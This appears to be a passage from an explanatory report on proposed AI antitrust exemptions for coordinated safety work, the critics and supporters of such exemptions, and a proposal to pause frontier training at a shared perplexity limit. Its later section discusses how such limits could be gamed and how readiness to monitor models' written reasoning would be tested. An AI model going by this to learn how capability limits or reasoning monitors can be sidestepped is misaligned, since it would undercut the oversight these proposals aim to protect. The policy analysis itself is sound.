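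Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but they seem to have lost it in later negotiations. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on 23 July, which went to the Judiciary Committee. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat Chinese Espionage* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), emphasised threat information and did not mention coordinated delays. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

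#### The critics

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies' plan a "cartel" the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few dominant companies both writing them and setting the pace of progress.

Gomez compares the plan to two earlier arrangements. In 1975, the US securities regulator gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. He writes that 25 years later there were still only three, and that they later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed control over who sold and repaired them.

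The credit-rating example is a good warning about the Standards Authority's plan to certify auditors, because a body that publishes no entry criteria can easily protect the auditors it already has. But a government agency created that barrier, so the example has little bearing on an antitrust waiver. The European exemption is closer to what Amodei requested. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere received the lowest score in SaferAI's study of safety frameworks and would have to meet standards written by larger competitors.

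FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was also hostile. He said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq also quotes him as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be shielding themselves from competition.

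Other officials doubted that companies needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow companies to cooperate on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Joe Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine safety work. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

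#### The companies' reply

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty can stop even lawful cooperation. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what developers may do together on safety. That December, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to AI Central. In early 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, but they had apparently not issued one by mid-November.

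Besides the federal agencies, a company's lawyers have to consider private companies, which can sue for triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. A favorable statement from the Justice Department binds neither group, although a judge may find it persuasive. Google's head of government affairs, John Connell, supported the Schiff and Banks bill because it would give companies clear rules for sharing threat information and working on standards. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, also supported the bill, arguing that companies would lose their excuse for staying silent.

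The developers do not all agree that they need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he did not think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed one to discuss safety, The Indian Express reported. The three had already been talking for several weeks, so legal uncertainty had evidently not stopped them from meeting, though it may have limited what they discussed.

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "safety" for different activities. Kanter's argument is convincing for jailbreak warnings and probably for most reviews of published policies, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree to slow down. Official guidance would probably be enough for the warnings and reviews. The Justice Department can also give a company a business review letter, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

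Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a selection of anonymous answers, so the survey is weak evidence of expert opinion as a whole. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

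Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution for an agreement on pace. The law would require developers to stop at defined danger levels. Companies that obey it would not be conspiring with each other, and it would also apply to developers that refused to join a voluntary body. Congress would still have to define those levels, and it would probably rely heavily on the companies' expertise.

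### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

OpenAI and Anthropic are already arguing in public about how to define such levels. The plan that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, under which developers would stop at a common limit until they can monitor their models better, uses perplexity as its yardstick, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss. If the model gives the correct token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of $p_i$ at each of $N$ steps, then

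$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions lower both numbers.

Pachocki put the loss on OpenAI's current test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and he expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

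On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported Pachocki's approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

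Each company can publish its own figures and choose its own limit without an agreement. If the companies promise to observe the same limit, they face the legal problems of a joint pause. Publishing the figures also helps competitors, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's would give them a clearer picture of its progress.

#### How the choice of measure affects competition

A limit on capability most restricts the developers whose models score highest on the chosen measure, so even a measure proposed in good faith can give some companies an advantage.

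| Choice | Developers it could favour |
|---|---|
| Loss on computer code | Those with weaker coding models, which reach the limit later |
| Loss on any text | Those that get most of their progress from reinforcement learning |
| Computing power used in training | Those with efficient methods, which achieve more with the same chips |
| A fixed ceiling | Companies behind the leader, which can catch up while it waits |
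| A limit on the rate of progress | The leader, which can keep its advantage |
| A requirement for readable reasoning | Those whose models already reason in plain text |

OpenAI's figures come from code in its own internal systems. Outsiders cannot verify the results, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Using this code for a shared limit could put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its models may have trained on similar code and so predict it unusually well. OpenAI would then reach the limit before an equally capable competitor. But OpenAI would also be the only company able to choose the samples.

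Developers can report different average losses on the same text because their models divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Developers can make the figures comparable by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead, but they have to agree to do so.

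Kaplan argues that because perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a perplexity limit would push developers to do more of that training, which would give an advantage to those that are best at it. Longer reasoning creates a similar loophole, which Pachocki lists among the measure's weaknesses.

The choice between a ceiling and a speed limit also affects which company gains. Suppose the leader's model has a loss of 0.74 and its rival's has 0.80, where a lower loss means a more capable model. If no company may go below 0.70, the leader must eventually wait there, and the rival can catch up completely. If each company may instead lower its loss by 0.02 a year, and both do, the gap stays at 0.06. Altman and Brockman favour capability thresholds, while Amodei has proposed speed limits on self-improving AI. Both sides have safety reasons for their preference, so a company's preference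 does not reveal its motive.

Altman and Brockman want the first condition for crossing a limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. Pachocki's example was a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. A developer that relies on a different technique, such as examining a model's internal calculations, could have a safe model and still fail a test designed around written reasoning. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

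A safety body could make the choice fairer by asking an outside evaluator to assemble a secret set of text and code and test every developer's model on it. It could combine the results with tests of dangerous abilities, so that no company could escape the limit by improving in a way that perplexity misses. Members could also agree on the measures before they see each other's scores. However, the evaluator would need access to models early in training, which developers rarely give outsiders.
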